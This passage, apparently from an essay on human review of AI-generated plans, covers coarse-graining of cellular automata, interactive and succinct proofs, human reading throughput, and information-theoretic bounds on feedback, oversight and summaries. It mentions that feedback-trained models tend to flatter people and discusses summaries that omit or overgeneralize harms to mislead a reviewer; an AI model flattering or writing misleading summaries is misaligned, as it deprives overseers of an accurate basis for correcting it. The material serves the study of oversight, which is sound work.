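Even if a process has no general shortcut, there may be one for answering a coarse question about it. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld used a method called coarse-graining to look for such questions about the 256 simplest cellular automata, which include rules 30 and 54.

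1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells, and choose a projection, which replaces each block with a single symbol. At least two different blocks must share a symbol, so that some detail is lost.
2. Look for a second automaton that operates on those symbols.
3. Accept the pair if two procedures agree for every starting row: running the original for N steps and then projecting, or projecting first and then running the second automaton for one step.

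The second automaton then computes the exact answer to the coarse question. It replaces N steps on N cells with one update, so it makes 1/N² as many updates.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour-swapped forms. They did not know whether larger blocks would be enough to coarse-grain these 16. Song and Grochow searched all pairs of the 256 rules with blocks of up to seven cells in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020). They found 56 new reductions from one rule to another, but none for those 16.

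Rule 146, for example, produces a seemingly random pattern. If each block of three cells counts as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, in which black regions shrink at a steady rate. The discarded detail affects how individual cells later behave, but never the answer to the coarse question. The fuller study, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, gives a more familiar example in rule 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic. Counting the cars in each pair of cells is enough to follow the empty stretches and traffic jams without tracking individual cars.

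Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so it is a harder test. Blocks of six cells have 64 possible contents, which Israeli and Goldenfeld could reduce to 63 symbols without losing anything that affects the long-term behaviour. Larger blocks also gave modest reductions, eliminating 182 of 1,024 symbols for ten cells (the 2004 letter gives 181) and 1,131 of 4,096, or 28 per cent, for twelve. Rule 110 also has a far simpler coarse version, but it is hardly informative. It tracks whether a block contains the pattern 01010, which can appear only in the starting row, so the answer is always "no" from then on.

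The 2004 letter reduces rule 54 to the same kind of trivial answer, although the neural networks found plenty of structure in it. Both results can hold because coarse-graining requires exact agreement for every starting row, while a network can use any pattern that improves its predictions on average.

A 14-colour automaton that can simulate every other automaton provides a better example of an easy question about a hard process. Its designers left part of its rule table unspecified. When Israeli and Goldenfeld made the missing rules leave the cell unchanged, they found a coarse version with four symbols that never change. This version records only where three kinds of lasting structure are.

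A reviewer cannot assume that their question will be one of the easy ones. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which projections are valid, and that an observer can choose only among those. With a grid model, the AI system might be able to forecast total demand in each district quickly, but have to run the full simulation to find out whether one hospital keeps its power. The reviewer then needs some reason to believe the result.

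### Checking a result without redoing it

A proof can supply that reason. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI system, according to the newsletter Understanding AI in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second would take a person more than six months without a break. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein confirmed a later version of 76,000 lines in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

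Mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years, and computers checked this one within a day. The checker must go through every line, but someone who trusts it needs to read only the formal statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses.

*Interactive proofs* reduce even the checker's work by letting the checker ask random questions. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced them in the 1980s. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published a method for checking sums, now called the sumcheck protocol. Suppose four households, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, have entries 1, 0, 1 and 1. If a and b are the two digits of a household's number, the formula f(a, b) = 1 − b + ab gives that household's entry. The formula also has a value when a and b are numbers other than 0 and 1.

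1. The AI system claims that three households lose power. As support, it sends the formula g(a) = f(a, 0) + f(a, 1) = 1 + a. The reviewer's computer checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3.
2. The computer picks a random number, such as 5, and calculates g(5) = 6. The system must now show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) really is 6.
3. The system sends h(b) = f(5, b) = 1 + 4b, and the computer checks that h(0) + h(1) = 6.
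4. The computer picks another random number, such as 7, and compares h(7) = 29 with its own calculation of f(5, 7), which is also 29.

If the claimed total were false, the system would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false formula and the true one almost always give different values at a random number. The next claim is then false too, and this continues until the final comparison reveals the error. For a million households, the procedure takes 20 rounds. With arithmetic modulo a prime near 2^61, the system sends about 2,400 bits, and a false total goes undetected with a probability below 10^(−17).

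The final comparison still uses every entry of the record, so for a simple total the reviewer's computer could just add up the entries. The method saves work when the record comes from a long simulation. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed how to apply the same idea to each layer of a computation in turn, until the last comparison involves only the inputs, which here would be the plan and the starting state. The checking time depends on the size of the inputs and the number of layers, which can be far smaller than the total number of operations.

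*Succinct proofs* shorten the check further for simulations with many successive steps. In Joe Kilian's 1992 design, the AI system encodes the whole computation so that any error spreads throughout the encoding. It then commits to the encoding by sending a short digest, and reveals a few randomly chosen places for inspection. Micali later adapted the design so that the system can send the proof in a single message. The amount to check grows only slowly with the length of the computation. The guarantee is weaker than the sumcheck protocol's, because a system that could break the underlying cryptography could forge a proof.

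Digests can also make live questioning safer. If the AI system commits to the record before anyone asks about a household, it cannot later adapt its answers to the person asking. With a Merkle tree, which is a tree of digests, the system can show that an answer matches the committed record by sending about 20 digests of 256 bits each. This lengthens the exchange from 21 bits to about 5,000, which is still much shorter than the record.

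These methods weaken the link between depth and trust, because a reviewer's computer can quickly check a yes-or-no answer even when the answer depends on a simulation that no reviewer could repeat. But proofs do not reduce the number of bits needed to describe the record. Certifying a total adds no information about any particular household, and a proof covers only the questions that someone asked.

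Proofs also certify claims about a formal model. A proof that no household with a ventilator loses power applies to the ventilators in the record, the equipment in the simulator and the winters it simulates. If the model omits the wear on an old transformer, the proof remains valid and the power may still fail. Physicists face the same problem when they use simulations to decide what an experiment should show. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) warns that errors in a simulation can pass through the whole analysis and lead to false discoveries. Physicists therefore put substantial effort into measuring how their detectors drift and how uncertain their theories are. The equivalent for a grid model is to compare its past forecasts with actual outages.

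## Measurements on human reviewers and real summaries

A proof can spare a reviewer from repeating a simulation, but the reviewer must still read what the AI system sends, and people read slowly. To work out how much loss a reviewer must accept in practice, we need to measure how many bits a person can absorb in the time available and how close real summaries come to the best possible ones. Researchers have estimated both, but rarely for the review of plans.

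### Ten bits per second

The most widely discussed estimate is that people handle about 10 bits per second in almost everything they do. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reached this figure by collecting measurements made over most of a century. For each task, they counted only the differences in behaviour that affect the result, calculated the entropy and divided by the time taken. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) describes this rate as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove per second.

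An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist strikes the keys doesn't affect the manuscript, so it counts as noise.

Slow fingers might explain that result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so the champion took in about 12 bits per second.

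| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorizing a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognizing objects at a glance | 30–50 |

Zheng and Meister consider many of these estimates reliable only to within a factor of two. Their figure for reading, the task that matters most here, is well above 10 bits per second. It is based on eye movements, in which a reader's gaze rests on seven to nine letters at a time for 200 to 250 milliseconds. Actual reading speeds suggest a lower rate. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, give 238 words a minute for non-fiction, which is about 20 bits per second by the same calculation used for the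 typist.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, and judging a plan is a conscious task.

No task in the table requires much judgment, which is a more serious problem for plan review. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. They estimated that cognitive control, the process of selecting and prioritizing information, handles only 3 to 4 bits per second. Several of the higher figures in the table also come from world champions, so an ordinary reviewer may well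 be slower.

### What an hour of reading could convey

At 10 bits per second, an hour of reading conveys 36,000 bits. That is about twelve pages of English prose, because a page of 3,000 characters carries only about 3,000 bits as prose, although it could hold 24,000 in an efficient code. At 45 bits per second, the hour conveys 162,000 bits, or about 54 pages.

The next table applies these two rates to some of the summaries of a million households.

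| Summary | Bits | Time at 10 bits per second | Time at 45 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number of outages, at even odds | 11 | 1 second | under 1 second |
| Exact list of 1,000 harmed households | 11,400 | 19 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Every outage, at a 1% chance each | 81,000 | 2¼ hours | 30 minutes |
| Every household at even odds, 10% of entries wrong | 531,000 | 15 hours | 3¼ hours |
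| Every household at even odds, exactly | 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 6 hours |

If each household has an even chance of an outage, the best summary a reviewer can read in an hour gets about 39 per cent of entries wrong at 10 bits per second and about 27 per cent wrong at 45 bits per second. So even at the higher estimate of reading speed, a reviewer can't read an accurate household-by-household account in an hour. A list of 1,000 serious harms fits easily into the hour at either speed.

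These times are optimistic because they assume that people can read an efficient code as fast as prose. Efficient codes look like random symbols, and Zheng and Meister note that expert typists slow down drastically when copying random characters. The top speed for memorizing binary digits, about 5 bits per second, is probably a better guide. At that rate, the exact record would take 56 hours to read.

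The figure of 36,000 bits also doesn't measure how much meaning a person can absorb in an hour. "No household loses power" has 24 characters, so by the typist's arithmetic it carries about 24 bits, yet it determines the values of a million entries. This is consistent with Shannon's limits, which apply to averages over many possible messages. The review *Information Theory and Cognition* says the theory has been hard to apply to cognition partly because cognition deals with one particular message.

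In a further explanation, Xie and Alanwar treat a word as an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share. The word "car" takes a few bytes to send, and the listener supplies the idea of a box on four wheels. An engineer who reads "transformer failure at the northern substation" can supply much of what follows from it, while a newcomer to the grid learns far less from the same bits. The entries in people's codebooks also differ, so the reader may not picture what the writer had in mind.

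The number of bits in the same stretch of speech depends on what the analyst counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) reports about 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for the words. No comparable figure exists for the consequences of a plan. The throughput estimates are therefore most useful for checking summaries that list many unrelated facts, where a reader can't infer one entry from another.

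### Human judgment as a two-stage channel

Reading speed is only part of what limits a reviewer, who also has to form a judgment and express it. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models this as a channel with two stages,

U → H → Y.

U is what the person really wants in a given case, H is the judgment they form, and Y is the feedback they give, such as a rating or a choice between two answers. An AI system must choose an action using only Y and the public context S. The capacity C is the smaller of the capacities of the two stages, forming the judgment and giving the feedback, averaged over contexts. Cao expects the first stage to be the usual bottleneck.

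Cao gets a lower bound on error by supposing that the person might want any one of M different things, each with its own best action. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best action for what the person wants has a loss of at most ε, and an action suited to any of the other things has a loss of at least ε + Δ.

1. If all M targets are equally likely, it takes log₂ M bits to identify the right one.
2. Everything the system learns about the target passes through H and then Y, so it learns at most C bits.
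3. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, anyone who guesses with only C bits of information is wrong with probability at least 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M.
4. Each wrong guess costs at least ε + Δ.

The average loss is therefore at least

(ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M),

or zero if this is negative. For example, suppose there are 1,024 possible targets, a right guess costs nothing and a wrong one costs 1. If the feedback carries 4 bits, the system must be wrong at least half the time. Getting the error down to 10 per cent requires at least 8 bits.

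Cao stresses that the bound does not depend on the number of training examples, so more labels alone cannot overcome it. In the model, this holds because each case has its own U, which feedback about other cases does not reveal. The limit applies to one round of feedback of a fixed kind. If the system could ask the same person further questions about the same case, the answers together could carry more than C bits.

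The same reasoning applies to plan review in the other direction, with U as the right decision, H as what the reviewer understands from the summary, and Y as the verdict. But if the only options are to approve or reject, M is 2 and the formula gives zero for any C. Shannon's exact formula for an even choice, 1 − H(D), still applies, and it implies that a reviewer who gets only half a bit of relevant information per decision must be wrong at least 11 per cent of the time.

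### The upper bound and its assumptions

Cao pairs this floor with a ceiling from PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a trained system can do on new cases than on its training examples. Let Q be a distribution over possible systems, fixed before training, and P the distribution after training on m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average loss on new cases ≤ average loss in training + √((KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

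KL(P‖Q) measures how far training has moved the system away from Q. Cao proves that its average is at most

mC + m I(U; S) + ρ + a term for the choice of Q.

I(U; S) is what the context alone reveals about the person's wishes, and ρ limits how much information unrelated to those wishes the system learns from the data. Capacity thus appears in both bounds. Once training has extracted all the useful signal from the feedback, more training can only fit quirks of the channel, such as a rater's taste for flattery. Cao suggests that this explains why models trained on human feedback tend to flatter people.

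The two bounds can be far apart. If KL(P‖Q) grew as large as the first term allows, the square root would be at least √(C/2), with C in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). This reaches 1, the highest possible loss, at about 2.9 bits. In the example with 4 bits of feedback, the lower bound is 50 per cent, and the upper bound could exceed 1 and so rule nothing out. KL(P‖Q) may be much smaller in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

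Both bounds assume that cases are independent and that feedback on one case does not affect feedback on the next, which a tired reviewer would violate. The lower bound also requires the M targets to be clearly distinct. The upper bound requires a limit on ρ and applies to a loss calculable from the feedback. This is the same loss as the lower bound's only if it matches the true loss on average and the training examples come from the same mixture of targets. Capacity controls the upper bound only on average, not for each training run. Cao gives no value of C for any real person and lists measuring it as a priority for future work.

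### When the reviewer checks only some decisions

A theorem from 2026 replaces the unknown capacity of a person with quantities that an organization could count. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, considers an AI system that makes a long series of yes-or-no decisions. Each is right with probability σ. A reviewer checks a share B of them and corrects a share c of the errors among those. The error rate is then ε₀ = 1 − σ without review and ε₁ = (1 − σ)(1 − c) with it. The delegation capacity is

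C(B) = (1 − B)(1 − H(ε₀)) + B(1 − H(ε₁))

bits per decision. Suppose the system is right 80 per cent of the time and review catches 70 per cent of errors, so the two error rates are 20 and 6 per cent. The capacity is 0.28 bits with no review, 0.48 with half the decisions reviewed and 0.67 with all of them reviewed.

The proof treats each decision as a bit sent over a noisy line, and review reduces the noise. Information can pass reliably at any rate below C(B) but at no rate above it. Reliable transmission requires an encoder that spreads the information over many decisions, as an error-correcting code does, and real decisions have no such redundancy. In the example, 87 per cent of decisions are right when half are reviewed, while the capacity formula corresponds to just over 88 per cent.

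The theorem also assumes that reviewers pick decisions at random, at a fixed rate, and log which ones they checked. Without the log, the capacity with half the decisions reviewed falls from 0.48 to 0.44 bits. A sensible reviewer would learn from earlier decisions and concentrate on suspicious ones, but Azevedo does not solve that case.

Like Cao, Azevedo relies on Fano's inequality and on the fact that later stages cannot restore lost information. But Cao's model limits how much a person can convey about one case, while Azevedo's limits how many cases the person can check. Neither model includes the length of a summary. In Azevedo's model, a poor summary would lower the catch rate c, which someone could measure by planting known errors in plans and counting how many the reviewer finds.

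*Minimal Oversight* also describes a mistake in measuring an AI system's reliability. If the system is right 67 per cent of the time and review corrects 70 per cent of its errors, 90 per cent of the final results are right. Anyone who judges the system by those results will think it 35 per cent better than it is, and may then cut the reviews that corrected its errors. An overseer deciding how far to trust a planner's summaries should therefore score them before anyone corrects them.

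### A rate-distortion curve for news summaries

Other researchers have measured the summaries themselves. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, Arda and Yener (2025) note that the form of a compressed file does not matter because a decoder turns it back into a reproduction, but a person reads a summary as it stands. The distortion d(s, t) therefore has to compare the summary s directly with the text t.

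Their rate is the length of the summary as a share of the length of the text. The summarizer rate-distortion function is

R_S(D) = min I(S; T | length of T) / (average length of T),

over all ways of writing summaries with average distortion at most D. They measure information in letters, where a letter is any symbol of the alphabet, such as a word or part of a word. A summary of a given number of letters can carry at most that many letters' worth of information about the text. It follows that no summarizer whose summaries are a fixed share of the text's length can have a rate below R_S(D).

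In their small example, the texts are 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111, all equally likely, and the permitted summaries are 0, 1, 00 and 111. A table assigns a distortion to each pairing of text and summary. With summaries of one symbol, a quarter of the text's length, the lowest average distortion is 0.75. Allowing two symbols lowers it to 0.25, and allowing three lowers it to zero. The theoretical limit for zero distortion is half the text's length, because two bits are enough to tell four texts apart. The real summarizer needs three quarters because the only exact summary of 0111 is 111, so the extra quarter comes from using permitted summaries instead of an ideal code.

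Arda and Yener compute the curve with a version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which they run separately for each text length before combining the results. This is infeasible for real articles because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows about 10^50 ten-word texts, and their collection contains only about 300,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They therefore approximate the curve in four steps.

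1. A language model called BGE-M3 turns each article into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its content.
2. The distortion is the squared distance between the embeddings of the summary and the article.
3. They treat the embeddings as draws from a Gaussian distribution and calculate how much they vary in each direction.
4. They choose an error level c. Directions with a variance below c get no information, and a direction with a higher variance λ gets ½ log(λ/c). Adding these up gives one point on the curve, and other values of c give the rest.

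Arda and Yener tested three summarizers that predate today's chatbots, BART and two versions of PEGASUS, on 11,490 articles with an average length of 965 tokens. The target summary lengths ranged from 1 to 50 per cent of the article. BART and the PEGASUS trained on the same kind of news did about equally well, and the PEGASUS trained on a different collection did worse. All three stayed above the calculated curve, which Arda and Yener call a plausible lower bound.

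The curve is not a proven bound for real articles, because embeddings are not exactly Gaussian. It rises to infinity as the distortion approaches zero, even though a copy of the article has zero distortion at a rate of 1. The curve also depends on how the language model's output is combined into one embedding. Averaging over all tokens gave a lower curve, so Arda and Yener chose another method.

The curve probably also understates how long a readable summary must be. It allows any sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, so each token could carry almost 15 bits. In English, a token is about three quarters of a word and carries only about 4 bits, at one bit per character. The minimum length for a summary in ordinary prose could therefore be three or four times as great.

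Squared distance between embeddings has another weakness as a measure for reviewers. Replacing "the hospital keeps its power" with "the hospital loses its power" may barely change the embedding of a long report, and nobody can tell from the distance which fact is missing.

### Counting unanswered questions

A summary's loss is easier to interpret when it is measured with questions and answers. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (Claypoole, Gong and colleagues, 2025) represents a document by the questions it can be used to answer. A summary's distortion is the share of those questions that it cannot help answer, and its rate is its length in words. The paper compares two summarization methods in a single illustrative graph.

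Several of the same researchers tested the idea on a larger scale in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (Gong, Sur and colleagues, November 2026). They used QuALITY, a set of 300 English passages of about 5,000 tokens each. QuALITY includes 2,523 human-written multiple-choice questions, but the researchers generated new ones to test the summaries.

1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 divides each passage into segments of at most 200 words and arranges its content as a hierarchy, with main points at the top and details below.
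2. It turns each point into multiple-choice questions.
3. The model under test summarizes the passage at several increasing lengths.
4. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answers the questions from the summary alone. The distortion is the share it gets wrong.

Larger models generally gained more accuracy for each extra word. The small models GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini did about as well as larger ones below about 300 words, but made little use of the extra space above about 500. Small models also tended to miss the longer target lengths. In some cases, a longer summary led to more wrong answers. Gong and colleagues suggest that inconsistent or invented statements in the longer summaries may have confused the model that answered the questions.

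They also tested giving the system the question before it chooses what to show. The system then picks out parts of the passage instead of summarizing it, and it can use the hierarchy to find them. Using the hierarchy gave a better trade-off between length and accuracy than searching for sentences with similar embeddings, which worked well for short extracts but soon stopped improving. For a reviewer with follow-up questions, an index of the consequences by importance might be a useful addition to a summary.

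The scores depend on the quality of the questions and the reader. One language model wrote the questions and another answered them, so no human reader took part. The answering model may also have guessed some of the multiple-choice answers correctly or already known them. Asking the same questions without a summary would show how much of the score comes from guessing and prior knowledge.

### Avoidable and unavoidable loss

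Gong and colleagues propose an ideal curve to compare real summaries against. Each question has a statement that answers it, and the statement's rate is its word count. The ideal summary answers k questions in the fewest words by using the k shortest statements. If four statements are 5, 8, 12 and 25 words long, the ideal summary needs 25 words to answer three of the questions and 50 to answer all four.

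The ideal curve separates the loss that is unavoidable at a given length from the loss a better summary could avoid. Suppose there are 20 questions about a plan, each answer takes ten words, and the summary may have 120 words. Even an ideal summary answers at most 12 questions and leaves eight unanswered. If the actual summary leaves 11 unanswered, the other three are avoidable. A higher word limit could reduce the unavoidable loss, but reducing the avoidable loss requires a better or more honest writer.

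This ideal is not a strict lower limit, since one sentence can answer several questions. "Every hospital keeps its power" answers a question about each hospital in far fewer words than separate statements would. The ideal curve also takes the shortest facts first, though in the example the 25-word fact might be the one about the ventilators. Scoring main points separately from details helps, but a hierarchy that follows the original text's emphasis may rank a rare harm low. A reviewer would need to give questions about such harms more weight.

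Comparing summaries can reveal some avoidable loss without an ideal curve. When a longer summary answers fewer questions than a shorter one by the same model, the extra loss was avoidable because the model could have sent the shorter one. Claypoole and colleagues account for this in their curves by plotting the lowest distortion reached at or below each length. If two models write summaries of the same length and one summary answers more questions, the extra loss in the other was also avoidable. These comparisons can't prove that the remaining loss was unavoidable, because a better summarizer might reduce it.

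The theory can sometimes be used to determine whether lack of space forced a particular omission. A list of 1,000 harmed households, each identified by a six-digit number, has about 7,000 characters and fits on three pages. If a five-page summary leaves some of those households out, lack of space does not explain the omission.

A summary can also mislead by generalizing too far. Suppose that 10,000 households lose power, all but 40 of them for less than an hour. A summary that leaves out duration is incomplete, but one that states "outages last less than an hour" overgeneralizes and gives the reviewer no reason to ask about the 40. If readers of both summaries answer a yes-or-no question about longer outages incorrectly, a test that counts wrong answers treats the summaries alike. Under logarithmic loss, a reader who thinks both answers equally likely loses one bit, while a reader whom the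 summary has made 99.9 per cent sure of the wrong answer loses about ten. Overgeneralizing is usually easy to avoid, here by adding the five words "for all but 40 households".

### From texts to plans

Arda and Yener scored summaries of news articles, and Gong and colleagues scored summaries of long passages. In both cases the full text was available and contained everything the summaries were scored on. But the text of a plan often leaves out the plan's later effects. If someone applied the question-answering method to the text of the grid plan, a summary could get a perfect score by including the answers to every question about the new switching rules, without mentioning a single outage.

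A test for plan review would have to take its questions from the consequence record. Researchers could run a plan in a simulator and write questions about what happened, including rare harms and harms that arise only in combination. Human reviewers would then read summaries of different lengths under a time limit, answer the questions and decide whether to approve the plan. Giving some reviewers the answers to all the questions would show how many bad decisions come from the summary and how many from the reviewers' own judgment.
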